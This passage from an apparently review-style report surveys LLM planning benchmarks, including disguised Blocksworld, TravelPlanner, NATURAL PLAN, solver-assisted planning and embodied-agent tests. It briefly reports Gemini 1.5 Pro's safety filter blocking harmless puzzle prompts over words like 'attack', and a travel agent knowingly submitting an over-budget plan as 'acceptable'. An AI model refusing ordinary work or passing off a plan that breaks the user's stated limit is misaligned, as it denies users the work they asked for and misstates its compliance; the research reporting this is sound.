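Drew McDermott introduced disguised puzzles to the International Planning Competition in 1998, to check that the competing planners did not depend on a particular domain. His Mystery domain was about moving cargo in vehicles with limited fuel, but its actions and facts had unrelated names. Kambhampati's group disguised Blocksworld in the same way to compare scores on the original and disguised versions. An early version of *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* describes two forms of this Mystery Blocksworld. The deceptive form uses real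 words with irrelevant meanings, and the random form uses strings of letters and digits.

In the deceptive version, picking up a block becomes "attacking" an object, which the model can do only if "province" and "planet" are true of that object and there is "harmony". The action makes all three preconditions false and one new fact true. The table gives the preconditions and the new fact in all three wordings.

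| Part of the rule | Ordinary | Deceptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | pick up | attack | 1jpkithdyjmlikck |
| Precondition | clear | province | aqcjuuehivl8auwt |
| Precondition | on the table | planet | 51nbwlachmfartjn |
| Precondition | hand empty | harmony | 3covmuy4yrjthijd |
| True afterwards | holding | pain | gk5asm3f7u1fekpj |

The deceptive form also turns "unstack" into "feast", "put down" into "succumb", "stack" into "overcome" and "is on top of" into "craves". The six-step plan for the three-block tower at the start of this report becomes "feast C from A, succumb C, attack B, overcome B from C, attack A, overcome A from B".

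### GPT-4's results in 2023

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* gives how many of 600 tasks GPT-4 solved. A dash means the paper reports no result.

| Prompt | Ordinary | Deceptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no worked example | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| English, one worked example | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| English, one worked example that writes out each state | 214 | 54 | – |
| PDDL, no worked example | 106 | 3 | – |
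| PDDL, one worked example | 75 | 17 | – |

When prompted in English, GPT-4 did about as well on the ordinary version without a worked example as with one, but it solved almost none of the problems in the renamed versions without one.

The paper's appendix includes one task in all three wordings. A red block is on a blue one and a yellow block is on an orange one, and the goal is to put the orange block on the red one. With ordinary words and one worked example, GPT-4 wrote a valid plan, though it used six steps when four would have been enough. With the deceptive words, it unstacked the equivalent of the red block, put it down and then "attacked" (picked up) the equivalent of the yellow block, which is illegal because that block is not on the table. GPT-4 made the same illegal move with the random strings. In both renamed versions, its first four actions were unstack, put down, pick up and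 stack, in the same order as in the worked example. In this case, GPT-4 seems to have copied the example's sequence of actions without checking whether it fitted the task.

GPT-4's plans for the renamed tasks were also not close to correct. The group gave GPT-4's plans to LPG, a classical planner that can repair a faulty plan. For ordinary tasks, starting from GPT-4's plan cut LPG's average search from 15.8 steps to 8.9. For deceptively renamed tasks, the search averaged 16.1 steps, slightly more than when LPG started without a plan.

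### The retrieval argument

The group's argument has four parts:

1. Renaming leaves the structure of the task intact. Every state, action and valid plan in the ordinary version has exactly one counterpart in the renamed version.
2. A system that plans from the stated rules would therefore do equally well on both.
3. Language models do far worse on the renamed version.
4. Their plans for the ordinary version must therefore come from familiar patterns in their training text and not from reasoning about the rules.

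Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, calls this process "approximate retrieval". A database returns exactly what someone stored in it, whereas a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word. When GPT-4 did better than GPT-3 on Blocksworld, it might have become better at planning, or it might have had more text to retrieve from. Because a model can train on much of the web, a good score alone doesn't separate these explanations. To separate them, Kambhampati made retrieval less effective and checked whether the score fell.

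Results from newer models strengthened the argument. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) gave the same 600 tasks to models from several companies. With no worked example, Llama 3.1 405B solved 62.6% of the ordinary tasks but 0.8% of the deceptive ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 54.8% and 0%. The highest score by an ordinary language model on the deceptive tasks, with either kind of prompt, was still GPT-4's 4.3%, although several newer models had overtaken it on the ordinary version. If those models had improved at planning in general, some of the gain should have carried over to the deceptive tasks. The 600 tasks had also been public since 2022, so some of the gain may have come from seeing them in training.

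Renaming preserves a puzzle's structure, but it may still affect some planners. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 tasks in every wording, in about a quarter of a second each, but it receives a formal file and never has to interpret English. A language model, like a person, has to read the rules and keep track of them while it plans, and the words may affect how well it does both.

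The conclusion also conflates reproducing a familiar sequence of moves with using knowledge of blocks to reason about a new task. Someone who knows that a block has to be free before a hand can lift it doesn't need to look up a list of preconditions at each step. Renaming removes that help, so a model that reasons this way would do worse even if it had memorised no plans.

### Reading, tracking and planning

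Language models process text in short pieces called tokens. A common word such as "clear" is usually one token, while a string of 16 random characters takes several, so the random version makes every fact longer and harder to tell apart from the others. Short labels can reduce this problem. Debnath and colleagues, for example, use names such as "pred7" and "act3".

PlanBench's ordinary and renamed English prompts differ in style as well as vocabulary. In *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, Huang and Zhang (2024) point out that the ordinary version explains the rules in fairly natural sentences, while the renamed version lists each action's preconditions and effects almost as PDDL does. To remove this difference, they wrote 100 ordinary Blocksworld tasks in the list style. GPT-4o solved 33 of these tasks and none of 100 renamed ones. Models also generally did better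 on ordinary tasks in the list style than in the natural style, so the difference in style can't explain the lower scores on PlanBench's renamed tasks.

Misleading words could interfere with planning in another way. People are slower to name the colour of the ink when the word spells a different colour, and they might well struggle to remember that "harmony" means an empty hand. The study with 50 people used only the ordinary wording, so it doesn't show how much worse they would do with misleading words. However, interference can't be the main cause of GPT-4's lower scores, because it did even worse with random strings, which have no misleading meanings, than with the deceptive words.

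Gemini 1.5 Pro's safety filter classed the prompts, which used deceptive words such as "attack" and "pain", as dangerous content and blocked every answer. Valmeekam and colleagues left its score blank. Counting the blocked answers as failures would have given Gemini a score of zero for a reason unrelated to planning.

A more direct way to test the reading explanation is to tell the model what the renamed words mean. In the same 2024 paper, the group added a list that translated every deceptive term back into blocks and hands, and suggested that the model use it while solving the task. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the tasks, compared with 35% of the ordinary ones. The group argues that a model able to combine translation with planning should have closed most of the gap. This is fair evidence against the idea that GPT-4 simply did not know what the words meant. But GPT-4 still had to translate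 the task, plan, and translate the answer back, and the prompt did not require it to write out the intermediate steps.

Huang and Zhang separated reading from planning by having GPT-4o translate each renamed task, including all the rules, into PDDL, and then having a classical planner search for a plan. This produced a correct plan for 70 of the 100 renamed tasks, compared with 0 when GPT-4o wrote the plans itself. GPT-4o could evidently read the renamed rules well enough to translate them. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) later found the same pattern, in which renaming sharply reduced success at direct planning but hardly affected translation.

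Using a rule is still harder than reading it. The renamed prompt is so close to PDDL that a model can translate it one sentence at a time. To write a plan, the model must also track which facts are true after every action, which is harder when the facts have names like "province" and "planet".

GPT-4's results suggest that part of its failure on the deceptive tasks came from losing track of the state. When the worked example included the state before and after each action, and GPT-4 had to write out the states too, its score on these tasks rose from 26 to 54 out of 600. Its score on the ordinary tasks rose only from 206 to 214. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* plays down the improvement on the deceptive tasks, but an increase of that size is unlikely to be chance.

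Writing out the state still did not prevent basic mistakes. In a deceptive version of the red and yellow task, GPT-4 listed the current facts correctly and then tried to attack the equivalent of the yellow block. It justified this by saying that the block was on the table, a fact missing from the list it had written one line earlier. The model misread the state before it had to search for anything.

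Telling GPT-4 about its mistakes helped much less in the renamed version. The group took 50 tasks of each kind that GPT-4 had failed and let VAL report the errors for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 then solved 41 of the ordinary tasks but only 5 of those renamed with deceptive words. If it had only overlooked a few facts, this feedback should have helped it repair more of the plans.

### A fine-tuned model that returned to the original puzzle

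In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) trained Qwen2-7B, a small open model, on 4,000 tasks from each of several planning domains, including Blocksworld in its ordinary wording. The model solved 98.5% of new Blocksworld tasks that needed plans of similar length to those in training, but only 13.5% of tasks that needed longer plans of 17 to 32 steps.

The model solved none of the renamed tasks, and none of its plans for them were executable. Huang and colleagues read these plans and found that the model often ignored the renamed actions and wrote plans for ordinary Blocksworld, with actions such as "put down". It did this even when they supplied the first renamed action as a hint. Many of the plans would have been executable in the original puzzle, but their objects did not correspond consistently to those in the task, and some objects existed in neither version.

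Here the model was plainly reproducing what it had learned in training, but it did not simply fail on unfamiliar problems. Huang and colleagues trained it on prompts with the sentences in shuffled order, then tested it on two new domains whose rules were new but described in meaningful words. There, 75.5% of its plans were executable, though none reached the goal. On the renamed tasks, where only the words were unfamiliar, still none of its plans were executable.

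Huang and colleagues mention a more optimistic reading, in which the model had recognised the disguised puzzle as Blocksworld. However, their renamed prompt kept the ordinary sentence patterns and left the phrase "on top of" unchanged in two places, so the model could have recognised the wording without seeing that the two puzzles had the same structure.

The result is also hard to extend to GPT-4. Training on thousands of examples had tied the small model's plans to the ordinary vocabulary, whereas GPT-4, in its published failures, used the renamed actions but in the wrong places.

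### What a score near zero could establish

The renaming test showed that scores on ordinary Blocksworld depended on the puzzle's wording. A model that solves 62.6% of the tasks in one wording and 0.8% in another does not have a general ability to plan from stated rules. Huang and Zhang's comparison is especially strong evidence for this because they kept the prompt style the same. A Blocksworld score from 2023 or 2024 would have been a very poor predictor of how a model would plan in an unfamiliar domain.

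The results are consistent with the models having memorised plans, but they do not prove it. A model would also score lower on the renamed puzzles if it relied on everyday knowledge about blocks or lost track of the strange names. Because nearly every model scored close to zero, the scores could not be used to rank the models or to identify which of these three problems was worst in each. The experiments with translation and written-out states were more informative about the cause than the renamed scores.

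A high score on the renamed puzzles would have been much easier to interpret, since a model can't get one by relying on the usual meanings of the words. No ordinary language model of the time came close to one, but in September 2024 OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 52.8% of the deceptive tasks.

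## Trip plans that must satisfy every constraint at once (2024)

PlanBench puts every rule of its puzzle in the prompt, but people who ask for help with a trip leave some requirements unstated. They name a destination and a budget, and assume the planner knows that they need somewhere to sleep each night. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from requests of this kind. The best agent in the paper produced an acceptable plan for 0.6% of the trips. Within about a year, other researchers had passed 90% with models of the same period, mainly by adding software that searched for plans or checked them.

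### Requests, records and rules

TravelPlanner has 1,225 requests: 45 for training, 180 for validation and 1,000 for testing. A trip lasts three, five or seven days and covers one, two or three cities. Easy requests come from one traveller with a budget. Medium requests come from groups of two to eight and add one more limit, such as a room that allows pets. Hard requests add three limits. Twenty graduate students wrote a valid plan for every request, spending about 12 minutes on each. Xie and colleagues then reset the budgets using the costs of these plans, because a generous budget would have made the task too easy.

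The agent has six tools for searching almost four million records. Of these, 3,827,361 are flights. The rest are 17,603 driving routes, 9,552 restaurants, 5,303 attractions, 5,064 places to stay and 312 cities. The agent uses another tool to save search results to a notebook, and the final planning step uses only these saved results. The agent must deliver a plan within 30 steps.

The designers assigned restaurants and lodgings to cities at random. In one of the students' plans, for example, a family visiting Grand Junction, Colorado, stays at "Lovely 1 BD on the Upper West Side". Because of the random assignment, a model can't plan from what it remembers about a city and has to use the database.

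TravelPlanner has two settings. In the "two-stage" setting, the agent gathers the facts itself. In the "sole-planning" setting, the prompt supplies them, with the cities already chosen, and the model only has to write the plan.

The benchmark has three classes of constraint. Environment constraints are gaps in the database, such as a pair of cities with no flight on the right day. They are not scored separately, because an agent that ignores one usually invents a flight or leaves it out, which breaks another rule. Commonsense constraints are eight unstated rules, and hard constraints are limits the traveller sets in the request. The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo met each commonsense and hard constraint on the test set. The commonsense and budget figures are averages over the three difficulty levels, and ranges give the rates for medium and hard requests.

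| Constraint | Facts gathered (%) | Facts supplied (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Commonsense** | | |
| Everything in the plan exists in the database | 34 | 76 |
| No key information is missing | 55 | 96 |
| Each day's activities are in that day's city | 68 | 84 |
| The route between cities makes sense | 48 | 99 |
| No restaurant appears twice | 84 | 90 |
| No attraction appears twice | 93 | 100 |
| Means of transport do not conflict | 75 | 68 |
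| The stay meets the lodging's minimum number of nights | 48 | 32 |
| **Hard** | | |
| Budget | 8 | 33 |
| Room rules, such as pets or smoking | 6–11 | 32–44 |
| Cuisine | 11 | 47–58 |
| Room type | 12–14 | 46–57 |
| No flights, or no driving (hard requests only) | 19 | 78 |

The hard constraints are all user constraints, but the commonsense constraints are of several kinds. A minimum stay is a world constraint, which the agent can read in the lodging's record. The first rule in the table tests grounding. The rule against eating at the same restaurant twice is an assumption about what travellers want.

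### Counting constraints and counting plans

Xie and colleagues score each class in two ways:

micro pass rate = constraints met, summed over all plans ÷ constraints that apply, summed over all plans

macro pass rate = plans that meet all their constraints in the class ÷ all plans

Full-plan accuracy, which TravelPlanner calls the final pass rate, is the share of plans that meet every commonsense and every hard constraint.

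Suppose two friends want to fly from Tulsa to Houston for three days, with $1,000 to spend and a whole apartment to themselves. A plan with flights for $440, two nights in an apartment for $300 and meals for $190 costs $930 in total and meets both requirements, but the apartment has a minimum stay of three nights. The plan therefore meets seven of the eight commonsense constraints, for a micro rate of 87.5% and a macro rate of zero. A second plan, for a solo traveller, has no commonsense errors but costs $640 against a budget of $600.

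| | Commonsense | Hard | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston trip | 7 of 8 | 2 of 2 | Fails |
| Solo trip | 8 of 8 | 0 of 1 | Fails |
| Micro pass rate | 94% | 67% | |
| Macro pass rate | 50% | 50% | |
| Full-plan accuracy | | | 0% |

Both macro rates are 50%, yet neither traveller has a usable plan.

### Why full-plan accuracy falls so fast

If a plan has n independent constraints and meets each with probability p, it meets them all with probability pⁿ. At 95% per constraint, 66% of plans with eight constraints pass, and 36% of plans with twenty. For 90% of the twenty-constraint plans to pass, each constraint would have to be met about 99.5% of the time. A TravelPlanner request has between nine and twelve constraints.

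On a real trip, one choice can affect several constraints. Ou, Vaduguru and Fried (2025), in *Analyzing Information Sharing and Coordination in Multi-Agent Planning*, give an example in which the only restaurant with vegetarian food pushes the trip over budget. The agent can't choose another restaurant, so it has to go back and find a cheaper flight. One error can also cause several failures. For example, an invented hotel breaks the first commonsense rule, and there is no record to confirm its price or room type.

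When GPT-4-Turbo was given the facts it needed, the product of its pass rates on the eight commonsense constraints was 12%, and its actual macro pass rate was 15.2%. When it had to gather the facts itself, the product was 1.7% and the actual rate was 2.0%. Treating the constraints as independent is therefore a fair approximation here, though it gives slightly low estimates. The low scores came from large failures rather than many small slips. With the facts supplied, GPT-4-Turbo broke the minimum-stay rule in two-thirds of its plans, so at most a third could have passed every constraint.

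Micro and macro rates can move in opposite directions. When Ou and colleagues let one agent decide which specialist agent should act next, rather than follow a fixed order, Claude Sonnet 4's full-plan accuracy rose from 15% to 25%, but its commonsense micro rate fell from 77.0% to 73.8%. They attribute this to better coordination within each plan, but the new system also delivered fewer plans (87.5%, down from 96.3%), and a missing plan counts as meeting no constraints. Among delivered plans, the micro rate rose from about 80% to 84%.

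### GPT-4-Turbo's 0.6%

When GPT-4-Turbo gathered the facts itself using ReAct, its plans met every constraint for six of the 1,000 test trips, or 0.6%. The other four models passed none. When GPT-4-Turbo was given the facts, it reached 4.4%.

Many failures happened before the agents started planning. Invalid actions accounted for 37.3% of GPT-4-Turbo's tool-use errors, and repetitive loops for another 6.0%. Some agents searched for flights in 2023, although the database covers only March 2022, and kept trying the wrong date after getting no results. On three-day trips, GPT-4-Turbo saved the results of 0.7 flight searches on average, while the students' plans needed two. Agents then filled the gaps with made-up details, such as flight "F1234567".

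Other failures look more like poor planning. One agent booked an 8:20 flight out of Houston and then scheduled two attractions and lunch there. Another, given the facts and a $3,000 budget, calculated that its plan cost $3,247. It chose a cheaper breakfast and lunch, which reduced the total to $3,216, and submitted the plan, reasoning that a small overrun might be acceptable. It had tracked the limit correctly but looked for savings in meals, although the flights and hotel made up most of the cost.

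Even when models were given the facts, their scores depended on how the prompt presented them. In *Can We Rely on LLM Agents to Draft Long-Horizon Plans?*, Chen, Pesaranghader and colleagues (2024) removed irrelevant records from the prompt and added two worked examples. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on the test set rose from 0.6% to 6.5%, above the 4.4% that Xie and colleagues reported for the stronger GPT-4-Turbo. With five examples, accuracy fell to 5.6% and the model invented more places.

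### NATURAL PLAN

*NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) removed tool use. It has 1,600 tasks on planning trips, 1,000 on meeting friends around a city and 1,000 on finding a free slot in people's calendars. Each prompt contains all the facts needed and five worked examples.

In one trip task, the traveller has 14 days for London (4 days), Bucharest (5) and Reykjavik (7), and must be in Bucharest between days 10 and 14 to meet a friend. Direct flights link only London with Bucharest and Reykjavik with London. The solution is Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14. The stays add up to 16 days because each travel day counts for both cities. This convention isn't in the request, but a solver can infer it from the numbers or the worked examples.

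Each trip task has enough constraints to leave only one solution, and an answer counts as correct only if it matches that solution exactly. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 34.8% of the trip tasks, GPT-4 31.1% and GPT-4o only 3.7%. On trips with ten cities, every model scored below 5%. The models didn't have to search a database, so failed searches can't explain these results. Asking the models to check and correct their own plans lowered their scores.

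These scores are now out of date. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash saturate the benchmark without any special method. Smaller models may still struggle. In the same paper, GPT-5-mini scores 88% on calendars, 24% on meetings and 2% on trips.

### Giving the search to a solver

In the renaming experiments, GPT-4o could translate puzzles into PDDL that it could not solve. Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, applied the same division of labour to TravelPlanner. They used an SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), a program that takes variables and conditions and either finds values that satisfy every condition or proves that none exist. Their method has four steps:

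1. The language model turns the request into a list of instructions in English, following three examples written by people. For a three-day trip, one instruction places the first journey on the first day and the last journey on the third.
2. The model turns each instruction into code. This one becomes `s.add(And(t_dates[0] == 0, t_dates[1] == 2))`, where the days count from zero.
3. The solver searches for a combination of flights, lodgings, restaurants and attractions that meets every condition.
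4. The model writes the result out as an itinerary.

With Claude 3 Opus, the solver-based method produced a valid plan for 93.3% of the validation trips and 93.9% of the test trips. GPT-4 reached 93.3% and 90.2%, and Mistral-Large reached about 67% on both. When given the necessary facts and asked to plan directly, GPT-4 had reached 4.4%, and o1-preview reached 10.0% on the validation trips. The solver hit its 30-minute time limit on only 1.3% of requests.

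The solver cannot read English, so the language model must have understood most requests well enough to state them formally, even though the same model had failed when it searched for plans unaided. But the model also had more information this time. The examples that Hao and colleagues wrote show how to encode each type of constraint, including rules that a model planning directly had to guess, so some of the gain came from knowing the rules. Search without the rules also does badly. A simple program that Xie and colleagues wrote to pick the cheapest options met all the user's limits more often than GPT-4-Turbo did (31.8% against 23.1%), but none of its plans met all the commonsense constraints.

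Cleaner evidence comes from four other problems, including allocating tasks and finding the shortest tour of several cities. Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o one travel example and a few lines describing each new problem. GPT-4o found the best solution in 72% to 100% of cases with the solver and in 0% to 4% without it. Each problem had only 25 cases, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

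With a reliable checker, a model can also solve most of these trips without translating them into a formal language. In *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (2025), Lee, Fischer and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash write a batch of plans, and a program scored each plan and listed its faults. The model then combined and revised the better ones, producing up to 800 candidates per trip. Its accuracy rose from 5.6% with a single attempt to 95.6%, and passing the unsolved trips to Gemini 1.5 Pro brought the total to 100%. Generating up to 800 independent plans and keeping any that passed reached only 55.6%, so the feedback improved accuracy well beyond what extra attempts achieved alone.

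The feedback has to be accurate to improve the plans. In Chen and colleagues' tests, four rounds of comments from a rule-based checker raised accuracy on the validation trips from 7.2% to 13.9%. With comments written by GPT-4-Turbo, accuracy was 6.7%, because the model missed real faults and objected to sound plans.

### Problems with the scoring

TravelPlanner checks constraints with ordinary code, but first a language model, GPT-4-Turbo, converts each itinerary from prose into a structured list of days, cities, meals and bookings. The model must also make each day's city agree with the stated journey and replace vague entries, such as eating on the road, with a dash. A good plan fails if the model misreads a restaurant's name, and a bad one may pass if it corrects an inconsistency.

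*Planner-R1* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this step by requiring the agent to write the structured list itself. This brought back the formatting problem seen in ALFWorld. The small model Qwen3-8B did not produce a valid list for any of the 1,000 test trips, so it scored zero on every measure regardless of how well it could plan.

Some of the unstated rules are also questionable. Zhang, Goh and colleagues (2024) object in *Planning with Multi-Constraints via Collaborative Language Agents* that a real tourist may return to a favourite restaurant or eat at the airport, both of which the checker rejects. Even the sample itinerary in TravelPlanner's planning prompt has the travellers eat at Olive Tree Cafe twice. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4 about these rules, the accuracy of their multi-agent system rose from 22.4% to 42.7% on 308 three-day test trips, but only from 31.7%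 to 33.3% on 60 validation trips. They ran each trip once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Training results support the same conclusion. Before training, the three small models in *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) produced no plans that met all the commonsense constraints. After the most effective kind of training, 42% to 46% of their plans did. The share that met all the user's limits changed by no more than about five percentage points, yet the share that met both sets of constraints rose from zero to about 32%. Most of that gain seems to come from learning what TravelPlanner counts as common sense.

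The checker has no rule limiting driving time, so it passes even impractical schedules. In one of the students' plans that passed, five people have dinner on the first day after driving 2,132 kilometres from Indianapolis to Grand Junction, which takes more than 19 hours.

### Recent results, with and without added software

Zhu and colleagues report the strongest results for models that plan without a solver or an external checker. In September 2025, they tested agents that gathered their own facts for the 1,000 test trips. GPT-5 passed 21.2% and o3 passed 11.3%. GPT-5 met all the user's limits on 71.1% of trips but met all the unstated commonsense rules on only 23.4%, so the commonsense rules were its main obstacle. It repeated restaurants, booked too few nights and sometimes invented hotels.

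Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B on 180 trips, using TravelPlanner's measures as the reward. Its accuracy rose from 0.6% to 56.9%. In a shorter training run that reached 47.0%, the model met all the commonsense rules on 78.5% of trips but all the user's limits on only 55.1%. It scored higher than GPT-5 overall but met the user's limits less often.

Every score above 90% comes from a model working with other software, although not always a formal solver. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides a trip into transport, lodging, meals and attractions. A fixed control program for each part prompts the model for suggestions, and a shared budget check sends the parts back for revision if their total cost is too high. *TriFlow* (2025) gives GPT-4o up to eight rounds of refinement. *AutoRefine* (2026) uses rules, skills and specialised subagents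 learned from earlier runs, and its accuracy falls from 80.6% to 60.6% without the skills.

| System | Help beyond the model itself | Full-plan accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, single agent (Ou and colleagues) | Search tools | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 (Zhu and colleagues) | Search tools and a calculator | 21.2 |
| Trained Qwen3-32B (Zhu and colleagues) | Search tools and a calculator | 56.9 |
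| *AutoRefine* | Learned rules, skills and subagents | 80.6 |
| GPT-4o (*TriFlow*) | Staged process with repeated refinement | 91.1 |
| Yuan and colleagues, facts gathered | Control programs and a budget check | 91.7 |
| Yuan and colleagues, facts supplied | Control programs and a budget check | 94.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus (Hao and colleagues) | Formal solver | 93.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, then Pro (Lee and colleagues) | Checking program, hundreds of attempts | 100 |

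The differences between the top scores mean little. Yuan and colleagues, *TriFlow* and *AutoRefine* used the 180 validation trips, while Hao and colleagues' 93.9% comes from the test set. Yuan and colleagues report beating the solver method by 6.7 points, but that method scored 85.0% in their rerun, compared with the 93.3% originally reported.

Added software can also take over most of the constraint tracking. In the harness that *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) describes, code removes unsuitable options before the model chooses. After each meal choice, the code takes that restaurant off the list and updates the remaining budget, using the same arithmetic as the official evaluator. A high score is good evidence that such a system can plan trips, but the model inside it may never have to handle more than one choice at a time.

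GPT-5's 21.2% result is more than a year old, and newer models may do better on TravelPlanner without such help. Newer travel-planning benchmarks such as DeepPlanning and TREK are still difficult for these models. In *TREK* (2026), GPT-5.6 produces a fully feasible plan for 46.2% of the solvable tasks.

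## Testing prediction, planning and goal decomposition separately (2024 and 2025)

GPT-5's score of 21.2% on TravelPlanner doesn't show how many plans failed because of poor database searches, unfamiliarity with the unstated rules or bad choices among known options. The pass rates for each constraint help, but they describe the finished plan, and one fault can have several causes. Three benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 were designed to narrow down the causes, mostly by testing parts of the planning process separately.

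A single success rate can be misleading about how well a model plans. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 models on household tasks in two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, the second of which has tasks that need more steps. In VirtualHome, 71.5% of GPT-4o's plans reached the goal, compared with 65.2% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview. However, 18% of o1-preview's plans failed before they could start, because the simulator couldn't read them or because they named objects or actions that did not exist, compared with 4% of GPT-4o's. Among the remaining plans, about 80% of o1-preview's and 74% of GPT-4o's reached the goal. The lower overall score is therefore no reason to think that o1-preview planned worse. This doesn't prove that it planned better, because the two groups of remaining plans cover slightly different tasks.

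### Four abilities and seven kinds of error

Li and colleagues test four abilities. For a task such as cleaning a stained fridge, they are:

- **Goal interpretation.** The model turns the instruction into formal facts that must be true at the end, such as the fridge not being stained.
- **Subgoal decomposition.** The model lists intermediate states: the cloth is wet, the agent is holding it, the agent is next to the fridge, the fridge is clean.
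- **Action sequencing.** The model writes the actions themselves.
- **Transition modelling.** The model writes the preconditions and effects of each action in PDDL.

Each test has the model do one part of the task, while existing data or ordinary software supplies the other parts. For example, when the model lists subgoals, a search program scores the list by looking for actions that lead from each subgoal to the next.

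Li and colleagues compare the model's formal goals and action rules with correct versions using an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's statements that are right) with recall (the share of the right statements that the model included):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Testing goal interpretation separately revealed errors that a plan alone would not explain. For "serve a meal", every model's goal put the chicken on the table, although the correct goal puts it on a plate. The models had translated the everyday phrase "put the chicken on the table" literally. For a task about having a drink, GPT-4o included an open freezer in the final goal, although opening the freezer was only an intermediate step. A planner could achieve either of these goals and still fail the task.

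For transition modelling, Li and colleagues also gave the model's rules to a classical planner and checked whether it could find a plan. Finding a plan doesn't show that the rules are correct. If the model leaves out a precondition, the planner has one less condition to satisfy, but the resulting plan may not work in the simulator. In VirtualHome, Gemini 1.5 Pro's rules led to a plan in 91.9% of cases, the highest rate of any model, but their F1 score was only 34.1%. GPT-4o's rules were closer to the correct ones, with an F1 score of 46.7%, but led to a plan in only 68.2% of cases.

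For action sequencing, the software sorts errors into seven classes. The examples below assume that the cloth for the fridge is in a closed cupboard. The last two columns give the number of plans with each error in BEHAVIOR, out of 100.

| Error class | Example | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The answer isn't in a form that the software can read | 0 | 0 |
| Hallucination | The plan uses a sponge that isn't in the room | 1 | 0 |
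| Wrong number of arguments | An action that needs two objects names only one | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong order | The agent wipes the fridge, then wets the cloth | 9 | 0 |
| Missing step | The agent takes the cloth without opening the cupboard | 36 | 6 |
| Affordance | The agent tries to open the cloth | 1 | 2 |
| Additional step | The agent opens the cupboard twice | 0 | 3 |

GPT-4o made 47 errors in the first six classes, and the other 53 plans ran to the end. Most of these errors were missing steps. The models also left out the step of having a seated character stand up before walking. Instructions written for people tend to omit such steps, as the kitchen simulation SIMMER also showed.

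GPT-4o succeeded on 47% of these 100 tasks and o1-preview on 81%. The error counts show that o1-preview did better mainly by leaving out fewer steps and putting steps in the right order. They don't show why GPT-4o left out a step. It may have failed to track that the cupboard was closed, or it may have lacked the information that the simulator requires an open cupboard.

Writing subgoals was no easier than writing actions. In BEHAVIOR, GPT-4o succeeded about as often with subgoals (49%) as with actions (47%), and o1-preview succeeded less often with subgoals (60%) than with actions (81%). Many agent designs have a language model choose the subgoals and leave the details to other software, but these results give little reason to think that choosing subgoals is the easier part.

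### Crafting tasks that have no solution

A good planner should also recognise when no plan exists. *Plancraft* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2024) tests this on the crafting screen of the video game Minecraft. The agent must make a particular item from an inventory that also holds several unneeded items. To make a green bed, for example, it smelts a cactus into green dye, places the dye and a white bed in a three-by-three crafting grid, and moves the finished bed to its inventory. The agent can only move or smelt items, and each time it must name the slot an item comes from, the slot it goes to and the quantity.

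Dagan and colleagues removed a key material from a fifth of the tasks so that no sequence of actions could produce the item. In one version of the test, they gave the agent an action called "impossible", which ends the episode. Choosing "impossible" is the only correct answer to an unsolvable task and counts as a failure on any other task.

The F1 score for these declarations combines precision, the share of declarations that were right, with recall, the share of unsolvable tasks that the agent declared impossible. An agent that declared every task impossible would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 20%, for an F1 score of 0.33. The table compares this baseline with the models, all of which could also look up recipes.

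| Model | Tasks declared impossible | F1 | Overall success without the option | Overall success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 0.32 | 30% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | 0.42 | 27% | 28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 0.64 | 53% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0% | 0.00 | 38% | 36% |

Llama 3.1 8B did no better than an agent that always gives up, and when it had the option to give up, it failed many tasks that it could otherwise have solved. Llama 3.3 70B was far more selective. Its figures imply that about seven in ten of the tasks it declared unsolvable really were, and that it caught a little under six in ten of all the unsolvable tasks.

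The fine-tuned model had trained on about a thousand expert solutions that used only moving and smelting. With only those two actions available, it scored 41%, the best of the four, but it never declared a task impossible. A benchmark with only solvable tasks would not have revealed this weakness.

The F1 score can't distinguish an agent that notices a missing ingredient from one that gives up because it is stuck. Removing a material also makes a task impossible in a fairly simple way, which an agent can detect by comparing the recipe with its inventory. The travel benchmark TREK later included infeasible trips, where the conflict is harder to spot.

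Plancraft also separates planning from knowledge of the game. When Dagan and colleagues added a search tool that always returned the correct recipe, the success rate rose from 22% to 53% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 12% to 27% for GPT-4o mini. Many of the earlier failures therefore came from not knowing the recipe. Even with the tool, Llama 3.3 70B solved 23% of the hardest tasks and GPT-4o mini solved none. Poor planning is a more likely explanation for those failures, although the agents may also have known what to do but put an item in the wrong slot.

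### Three tasks in the same grid

*LLM-BabyBench* (Malek, Choukrani and colleagues, 2025) tests prediction, planning and decomposition in a single world, so the same rules apply to all three tests. It uses the rooms, keys and doors of BabyAI but removes the limit on what the agent can see. The prompt describes the whole map in text, gives the coordinates of every object and explains all six actions, so the model does not need to explore or guess what the simulator accepts.

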